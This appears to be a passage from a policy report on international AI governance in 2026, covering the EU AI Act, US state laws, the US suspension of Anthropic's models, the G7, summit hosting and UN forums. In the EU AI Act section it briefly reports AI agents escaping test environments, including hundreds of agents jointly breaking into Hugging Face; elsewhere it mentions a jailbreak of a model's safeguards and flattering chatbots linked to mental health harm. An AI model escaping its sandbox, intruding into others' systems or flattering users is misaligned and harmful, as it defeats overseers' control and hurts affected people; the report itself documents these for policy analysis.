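Agreements can also go out of date. Mines still work much as they did in 1997, so the mine treaty's definition still fits. Kyoto's list of countries with limits was out of date before the limits applied, because China had grown so quickly. AI developers release new models within months of each other, while the next summit comes sixteen months after the last. An agreement that named particular models or set a fixed threshold for computing power would soon cover the wrong systems. A duty to test the newest models would last longer, especially if technical experts could update the tests without a new declaration. Under the Paris agreement, countries are similarly meant to set stronger targets every five years, but that is far too slow for AI.

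Finally, going ahead is easier when the absent country does not punish those who do. The United States did not penalize Canada for starting the mine ban or the EU for ratifying Kyoto. It did punish South Africa, although their dispute involved much more than the declaration. France faced no comparable punishment after the Paris AI summit. But many governments depend on American chips and models, so Washington can make a stronger threat than exclusion from one meeting.

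### Britain's separate record

Britain's record in these four cases, built by both Labour and Conservative governments, is almost the opposite of the American one. Britain ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in 1998 and cleared the last mines from the Falkland Islands in 2020. It cut its emissions by more than Kyoto required, helped by an earlier switch from coal to gas, and stayed in the Paris agreement through both American withdrawals. Keir Starmer attended the Johannesburg summit that Trump boycotted, and Britain and South Africa co-hosted the health fund's meeting there.

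The refusal to sign the Paris AI declaration was therefore unusual for Britain. Its behavior at the 2026 climate summit in Antalya offers some support for the official explanation, because it again rejected a text it considered too weak, this time with the United States absent. But in Antalya, Britain and its partners specifically wanted the text to mention fossil fuels, whereas British ministers never said what wording on AI governance or security they had wanted in Paris.

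Joining those earlier agreements also did little harm to Britain's relations with Washington. Britain did not need American permission to give up its landmines or American technology to burn less coal. But its AI Security Institute depends on access to American models, which Washington can interrupt. A British government that was willing to sign climate agreements without Washington might therefore be much more cautious about AI.

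## Whether rules can reach American AI companies without Washington

A company has to follow an international agreement only if a government with authority over the company turns the agreement into law. The European Union and several American states already impose legal duties on the leading AI developers without the federal government's consent. Many people still doubt that an agreement made without the United States can bind these companies, and they are partly right, because most of the existing duties concern testing, documents and reports, and Washington has shown that it can cut off foreign access to a model altogether.

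In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all based in California. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models, is based in London, so Britain could regulate part of its work directly. Most of the other leading developers are Chinese. *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the United States and China control 90% of the world's computing power. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, was reportedly raising money in June at a valuation about a fortieth of Anthropic's estimated value, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

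### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must document how the model works, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the material it used for training. Developers of the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Systemic risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

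Because the Act states these duties in general terms, independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show that they obey the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Both companies must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

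The safety chapter covers much of what companies promised at the Seoul summit, including a framework for deciding which risks are acceptable. But a regulator can now ask to see the framework and penalize a company that has none.

The EU has delayed some parts of the Act, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, but the main delays concern particular uses of AI. The rules for general-purpose models have kept to their timetable.

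| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

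The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says officials still prefer to start with technical talks and will use these powers where talks are not enough.

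The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One set asked about model security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents developers in their dealings with the office, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. He thinks the office now expects developers to have their documents ready.

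On 6 November the office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. In one case, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models had together broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and did not know how many had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

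By early November, the Commission had therefore only asked questions. Even so, no government could have backed such questions with fines when companies broke their Seoul promises.

The EU AI Office's biggest practical problem is a shortage of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, the office has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, and Virkkunen said the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing.

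A company can also avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. Meta withheld a new model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. For most developers, giving up a market of about 450 million people would cost far more than complying. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it does much less to constrain a model that a developer uses only in its own offices in California.

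### State laws in America

California can reach those offices. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

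SB 53 lets the state enforce a large developer's own safety policy, but the developer still writes the policy and can change it. If the change is significant, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law with similar duties also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*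 (2026). An auditor with access to a company might be able to check things it does not disclose, such as how well it protects its model weights.

The US Constitution bars states from making treaties with foreign governments, but a state can copy another government's law without a treaty. New York's governor, for example, presented the final version of the RAISE Act as building on California's law. Countries can copy the same provisions without negotiating.

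The state laws are too new to have much of a record. Virkkunen said in November that several states were investigating the recent incidents with AI agents. The fines are small for companies this large, so publicity and the threat of a lawsuit probably matter more.

State AI laws are also vulnerable to the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, so California can act without Washington's consent only until Congress decides otherwise. Congress cannot override the EU's law.

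### Testing agreements with Britain

American companies have voluntary agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute that let its experts use a model before release. The experts look for dangerous abilities, try to defeat the safeguards, and report what they find so the company can fix the problems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the institute, the US government and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total helping the company test the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before launching it in June 2026.

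These agreements have let the British government learn about new models earlier and in more detail than it would from a published safety framework. But the institute cannot force a company to delay a release.

Developers and the institute did not need federal consent to make the agreements, but they do need the US government not to object. The White House reportedly did object for a time in September. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has still not published its framework for reviewing advanced models, so it is unclear whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

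### The Council of Europe's convention

The United States and Britain both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, while Joe Biden was president. The Council, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, is separate from the EU. Countries that join the convention must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a way to challenge serious violations of their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

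The convention is much stricter for governments than for companies. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. According to press reports at the time, American negotiators wanted the treaty to leave out the private sector, and this option was the compromise. Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security.

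The convention binds a signatory only after that country ratifies it, and only once five signatories, including three Council members, have done so. As of June 2026, Britain had set no date for ratification, and the Trump administration is unlikely to ratify a treaty of a kind it rejects. Even if it did, it could probably argue that existing American law already counted as appropriate measures. The convention therefore cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic do anything unless a country that has ratified it passes a law for companies, which a country can do without the convention.

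### Pressure on foreign rules

The US government can punish other countries for regulating American companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Threats like this have worked before. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

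There is less evidence that American pressure has worked on the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said in July 2026 that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU did postpone its rules on high-risk uses, officially because technical standards were late and member countries had been slow to set up their authorities. American objections may have contributed, but if they had been the main cause, the EU would probably have first postponed the rules for general-purpose models, which affect American developers the most. Pressure might later lead the Commission to reduce fines or not impose them, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Partly for this reason, civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months would probably "set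 the tone for years".

American control of chips also gives Washington leverage. A new export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the rule as a way to stop companies in restricted countries from using American chips remotely. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts many buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could.

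The stated reason is the risk that someone will divert the chips to China, which is unrelated to those five countries' AI laws. But a government that needs American licenses for its data centers has a strong reason to avoid a dispute with Washington over AI regulation. Good relations are no guarantee, since Singapore belongs to the same network of testing institutes as the United States.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

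On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led it to suspend both for everyone. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The two products share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards for public use. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organizations.

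Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order did not explain the government's concern in detail, but officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon had warned them, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

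Anthropic had arranged for about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in systems such as energy, water and health care, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. These organizations lost access too. More than 120 specialists signed an open letter against the order.

The government relaxed the restrictions in stages and favored American users, letting around 100 American organizations regain access to Mythos first. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The EU was still negotiating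 for its own access to Mythos at that point, and the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

The problem extended beyond Anthropic. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The administration was now deciding which models could be released and to whom, even though it campaigns abroad against controls on AI.

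Foreign regulators can do little about an order like this. The EU can stop a company from selling a model in Europe, but it cannot make the company sell one there against American orders. If Washington barred all foreigners from a model and the AI Office used its right to examine it, the developer might be unable to obey both.

### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order, and the order dominated their discussions of AI. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune that the other six countries were "quite annoyed and upset". President Macron said it was good that American officials recognized the dangers of frontier models, but called the American response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch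 it off at any moment.

The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the most advanced American models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said such technology should be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Macron had spoken with President Xi Jinping before the summit, and Matt Pearl of CSIS thought he was trying to gain leverage by reminding Washington that France had other potential partners.

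The heads of the AI companies joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI instead wanted an international forum to set standards for testing. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, as quoted in Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

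The leaders left without an agreement on access, and the United States' allies did not obtain any limit on when it could cut them off again. Macron said in a closing press conference, published by the G7 Research Group, that the leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously. The United States joined that consensus. In the passage on frontier models, the leaders asked finance officials and regulators to assess the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

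Macron had predicted progress within weeks, and the controls ended two weeks later. In his announcement, Lutnick credited the government's work with Anthropic and the aim of strengthening American leadership in AI. The allies' complaints may have helped, but Washington made no public promise to them. Many allies had little choice but to keep working with Washington. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica the following week, and an executive at the Canadian company Cohere described their attitude as "We'll build around what we can't."

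### Which rules can reach the companies

Foreign governments can regulate what American developers sell in their countries. A country can require a developer to test and document a model, report accidents, and pay a fine if it doesn't, as long as the company values the market more than it dislikes the rules. The EU's market is large enough for this, but Kenya's probably isn't, and a developer might stop offering its newest model there. An agreement without the United States could help. If Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya adopted the same testing duties as the EU, a company would lose several markets by refusing and could meet all the duties with one set of tests.

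Rules about what a developer does internally before it sells anything are harder to impose from abroad. California can require reports on internal models, and Illinois will soon require audits, but Congress could override both requirements. As a condition of sale, a foreign government can require a developer to promise to disclose internal risks, but it would have trouble checking whether the developer kept that promise.

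Other countries also have no legal way to secure access to a model if Washington forbids it. They can bargain for access or develop their own models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that EU officials hoped for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections in November. They apparently do not think their own law is enough, even though it is the strictest that any foreign government has applied to American AI companies.

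## What keeps the summits going: hosts, staff and the United Nations

The AI summits have no treaty, joint budget or permanent staff, so they continue only if a government offers to host the next one. Hosts have been easy to find so far. Switzerland faced competition to host the 2027 summit, the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, and Japan has also expressed interest, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). The United Nations has also started its own meetings on AI governance, and China has founded a separate organization, neither of which needed American or British approval.

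### Why governments volunteer

A host gets the attention of foreign leaders, technology companies and the press, and can use it to attract investors. At the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion in investment, and pledges at the New Delhi summit reportedly came to about $250 billion. These announcements help the host politically, even though companies would have made some of the investments without a summit and may never make others.

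Governments rarely publish their reasons for hosting, but Switzerland has released two draft cabinet papers from 2025 under its freedom-of-information law. In *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the ministries responsible for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) said they wanted to show off Swiss AI research, encourage small Swiss companies to use AI, and help shape the international rules that a small exporting country depends on.

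The ministries also wanted to protect Geneva's position as a center of diplomacy. They wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move more of its digital policy to New York, that Gulf and European countries were trying to attract international organizations, and that the Trump administration's policies were shrinking the ones already in Geneva. American hostility to these organizations therefore gave Switzerland another reason to host a summit.

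Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the summit, told an industry forum in September 2026 that the main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Progress in international cooperation came second, as cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports. A host with these priorities needs a well-attended summit without a public quarrel, but it does not need a demanding declaration.

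Hosting is also cheap compared with the sums leaders announce. The Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA put Britain's costs at about 43 million Swiss francs and France's at €13 million before security. The investment Macron announced was more than 8,000 times the French figure. The ministries first budgeted about 5 million francs for Geneva, and the estimate has since risen to 6 million, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. They kept the figure low by inviting mostly ministers, because security for many heads of government would have added several million francs. They also planned to hold the summit next to AI for Good, an annual meeting that the UN's telecommunications agency runs in Geneva.

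The low budget lets smaller countries host, but it also makes them look for sponsors. The Swiss cabinet refused to provide new money, so the ministries had to find about 2 million francs in existing budgets or from outside. By December 2025 they had promises of 2.5 million francs from Swiss cantons, companies, foundations and universities. The government says it will not let sponsors exert undue influence, but the ministries' draft sponsorship terms offered anyone who paid at least 250,000 francs a speaker's place in the official program and six invitations to the core summit, which sells no tickets.

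### How one host chooses the next

There are no written rules for choosing a host. The previous, current and next hosts consult one another informally, according to UVEK and EDA, and the current host has a large say in who follows it. India therefore decided whether Switzerland would get the 2027 summit.

Switzerland campaigned for more than two years to host a summit. Rösti expressed interest at Bletchley and again in Paris, and from December 2024 Swiss officials kept in close contact with the Indian organizers. They helped chair India's working groups, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and budgeted 130,000 francs for the bid, including 50,000 for a stand at the Indian summit. In December 2025, other countries were also interested, and India had not yet given an official answer. President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, with Prime Minister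 Modi present, that Switzerland would host, as Swissinfo reported.

Seeking to host a summit gives the series some of the continuity it otherwise lacks. A country that wants to host has to help the current host, so its officials learn how a summit works before they organize one. But a candidate has a reason not to criticize the current host's draft declaration. Switzerland could hardly have pushed for stronger language in New Delhi while it was waiting for India's answer.

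The chosen host can then change the summit's focus, as France and India both did. In December 2025, the Swiss ministries thought it was too early to choose topics for 2027, because AI was changing so fast that any choice could be out of date within months. This flexibility is useful, but it also lets promises lapse when the next host has other interests, as happened with the Seoul promise on risk thresholds.

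### Borrowed staff

Most of the people who organize a summit have other jobs in government. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, leads the Geneva project with help from the foreign ministry. The plan is for the team to grow as the summit approaches, but without extra posts, so the ministries have to reassign staff. Afterward most of them will presumably return to their old work, and the United Arab Emirates will assemble its own team.

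The summits have no permanent secretariat, though the Oxford researchers proposed a small one. The longest-serving staff, such as the British team behind the International AI Safety Report, work on particular projects.

At an online workshop in May 2026, Swiss officials said they were considering how to make the summit series more permanent without duplicating the UN's meetings, according to Global Network Initiative. The participants, who came from five regions, asked for reviews between summits and a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a deadline for each. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, also consulted people ahead of the Geneva summit. Its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) describes "clear frustration" with meetings that produce principles and no action.

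A register would be an easy first step because one or two people could maintain it and no government would have to sign anything. It would also show immediately where a declaration, such as the one from New Delhi, makes nobody responsible.

### The plan for Geneva

The summit will take place at the Palexpo conference center on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), are using AI to increase prosperity for everyone and making sure people develop and use it safely and responsibly. The cabinet has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the program and bring in senior participants. Before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can hold their own events under the title "Road to Geneva".

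The summit and AI for Good will run back-to-back (NDTV, 2026). The Swiss ministries planned a week of events for more than 10,000 people around a two-day core. Their draft budget covers lunch for about 2,200 people during those two days. They wanted about five working groups to prepare declarations or agreements in advance, with advice from scientists, companies and campaign groups. If the groups do this well, the ministers will have something more specific to discuss than a general text.

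The Geneva summit is meant to produce another joint declaration, which governments would develop further in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). This would be a change, because each host so far has started with a new document. But the Swiss government cannot require the Emirati hosts to start from the Geneva text. The Swiss cabinet also wants partnerships and initiatives that outlast the event, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*, but it has not yet said what these would be.

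The text is unlikely to be strict if Rösti gets his way. In July 2026 he said that it was the UN's job to propose minimal regulation, that the industry should certify companies for good practice, and that he would regret it if the risks of AI dominated the end of the summit, according to cash's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*. In September he told Blick that he did not want to stifle innovation and that Switzerland's direct democracy could absorb risks without excessive regulation. Direct democracy may help the Swiss govern AI at home, but it gives them no control over a dangerous model that an American or Chinese company releases.

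Many Swiss politicians want a different summit, and members of every group in the lower house have called for it to center on global AI risks, according to Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues proposed a motion instructing the cabinet to use the summit to begin work on a binding treaty on severe risks from the most capable systems. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the cabinet opposed the motion in November but shared part of the concern. Later that month, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*).

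A treaty process would be far more ambitious than the result of any previous summit. It would also make the United States less likely to take part, and a host that mainly wants to attract AI companies has little reason to risk that. The Swiss politicians may still get some language on severe risks into the declaration, because domestic criticism could embarrass the government more than a sentence on safety would.

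### Whether Washington and London will take part

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the British government had announced whether it would attend. Rösti plans to invite the heads of government of the four earlier host countries and of Switzerland's neighbors, according to cash. He mainly wants other countries to send the ministers responsible for AI. The British prime minister would therefore be invited as the leader of a former host, while the United States would probably send an official such as Kratsios.

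Britain will probably take part, since its ministers have promised to attend all future summits and staying away would be hard to explain during its G20 presidency. It could still attend without signing, as it did in Paris.

Washington's decision is harder to predict. The administration still opposes global governance of AI, and the Swiss government's description of the summit prominently uses the word "governance". But the administration signed in New Delhi, and Rösti's preference for light regulation and investment is close to its own. The stakes are also lower at a meeting of ministers, because a junior delegation would attract less attention than an absent president.

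Swiss officials do not expect to change American policy. Rösti said it was clear that the United States would not wait for Switzerland and then follow its recommendations. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador preparing the summit, said in *Geneva as a stage*, an interview published by the engineering academy SATW, that a small country cannot impose its ideas and solutions. Rösti thinks Switzerland has more influence with companies and researchers, which could make the Geneva summit useful even if Washington sends only observers.

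The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will probably make little difference to American attendance. They take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the president decides whom to send and whether to sign a non-binding declaration. Congress can hold hearings on that decision and attach conditions to funding, and its members can travel to Geneva themselves. Congress could have more effect by passing a law on AI companies, but Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

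### A forum that can outvote the United States

The UN General Assembly has voting rules, which the summits lack. Each of its 193 members has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting is enough for most decisions. Its resolutions on AI do not bind governments, but it can create a new body and give it a task even if a powerful member objects.

UN members agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, a text on digital cooperation, to start a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The United States did not force a vote at that stage.

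It did so in February 2026, over the appointment of the panel's members, and lost by 117 votes to 2. The other 74 UN member states abstained or did not vote, so the result was less one-sided than it looks. Some of those governments may have preferred not to take sides against Washington.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a three-year mandate. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its preliminary report, the panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. According to Brookings's summary, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harm.

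The co-chairs decided not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore use the same report more easily, but they can also ignore it more easily, because it has no recommendations that anyone could check whether they followed. Before its next annual report, the panel plans to publish short papers on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. The paper on governance measures could be the most useful for future summits.

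The US government can still weaken UN bodies, especially by withholding money. But it cannot stop the panel from publishing, and American scientists do not need its permission to contribute evidence.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met at Palexpo on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings describes it as the first forum on AI open to all 193 UN member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. EJIL: Talk! counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, which suggests that around two dozen members did not take part. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the forum's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing good practices. The forum was not meant to negotiate a treaty.

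Six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' capabilities first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why summit hosts find development an attractive theme, as most of the governments they invite want to talk about it.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty as people use AI. China supported a joint statement with the Group of 77 developing countries, which did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Komaitis (2026) writes in *The Internet Had a North Star* that both countries attended but were reluctant to commit to anything collective. He thinks they see AI governance almost entirely as part of their strategic competition.

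The other governments were also divided on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI based on human rights law, while Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. Many governments that signed the New Delhi declaration do not treat human rights as a priority when they talk about AI, so the absence of human rights from the text is less likely to have been an American demand alone.

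Access to the technology was the one subject on which nearly everyone could agree, but agreement became harder once it involved money. Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly recommendations for a fund to help developing countries build AI capabilities. Asked whether Switzerland would contribute, Rösti said he had reservations, according to the news outlet cash. His government had recently cut development aid, and he did not want to make promises it might not keep or divide the money among more funds.

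The clearest new initiative was a coalition to protect children's rights in the age of AI, which 17 states and several international organizations presented on the second day. Switzerland had not joined, because it was waiting for its own draft law on online platforms. The UN had brought the governments together, and those that were ready to act did so without seeking everyone's agreement.

### Whether a forum without decisions is a result

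The main criticism of the Dialogue is that it produces summaries but no decisions. Komaitis argues that this is because governments share no goal for AI, whereas those that disagreed bitterly about the internet still wanted their networks to connect. To avoid conflict, participants said little about corporate monopolies, job losses, surveillance and military uses. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told Komaitis that "naming harms is not the same as governing them", and that some major frontier developers had not attended.

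UN officials have modest expectations. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, thought binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. He expected countries and companies to apply their own rules across borders instead.

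Defenders reply that a regular forum is itself a result. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare rules made elsewhere, argue about them and make them more compatible. Some participants in a private Brookings discussion in July called the Dialogue the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance. One thought the UN could coordinate existing bodies instead of writing new rules. Even Komaitis calls the meeting "far from a failure", because such a broad discussion would have been hard to imagine a few years ago.

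This defense is reasonable for the panel, because it has members, a task and three years to carry it out. It is weaker for the Dialogue, whose current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres, its most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of 2026. The General Assembly could vote to extend the mandate, and the United States could not block this alone, but until it does, the Dialogue is not a standing forum.

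The New York session is about a month before the Geneva summit. The UN could present the panel's new evidence in New York, and the summit's smaller working groups could then agree on what to do about it. If the organizers don't coordinate, ministers may make nearly identical speeches at both. Participants in the Swiss workshop complained that the growing number of AI meetings was already a governance problem.

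Governments may discuss the most sensitive security questions outside both meetings. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded in July, David Edelman and Ryan Hass discuss Presidents Trump and Xi's decision to resume official talks on AI. The American and Chinese governments both worry that terrorists or criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hass, a former American official, called the Biden administration's one attempt at such talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. The two sides later agreed on a hotline, which suggests that better preparation can help. A group of 193 countries would have taken much longer to agree on one.

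### China's alternative

China offers other countries its own institutions for cooperation on AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi promoted the idea later that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found the organization at the next Shanghai conference, held from 17 to 20 July 2026.

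The conference combines diplomacy with a trade fair and academic meetings. Before it opened, officials promised more than 1,400 guests, 140 forums and 300 new products. China's economic planning agency used it to publish examples of AI projects in more than 20 countries and a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open technology and security. According to Brookings, China presents itself as a partner that helps countries build their own capabilities, in contrast to an exclusive club. China's offer is similar to the one Kratsios made in New Delhi, but with Chinese technology.

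The organization looks weak so far. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that few of its signatories were senior figures, that no Western country had joined, and that few African ones had. They thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. The New Delhi declaration has more than three times as many endorsers, although joining an organization is a bigger step than endorsing a text. Chinese companies have probably helped other countries more than the organization has, by releasing open models that anyone can download.

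American absence has helped China somewhat, mostly by reducing competition. When Xi promoted the organization to Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025, President Trump was not there to make a competing offer. But the American and British refusal to sign in Paris cannot explain much of this. China had called for a larger role for developing countries long before then, and Britain and the United States would not have joined a Chinese-led organization anyway.

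Unreliable access to American technology has probably helped China more than refusals to sign summit declarations. A government choosing a supplier cares more about whether the service will keep working than about who signed a statement in Paris. The Brookings participants said several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less available or affordable. After the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

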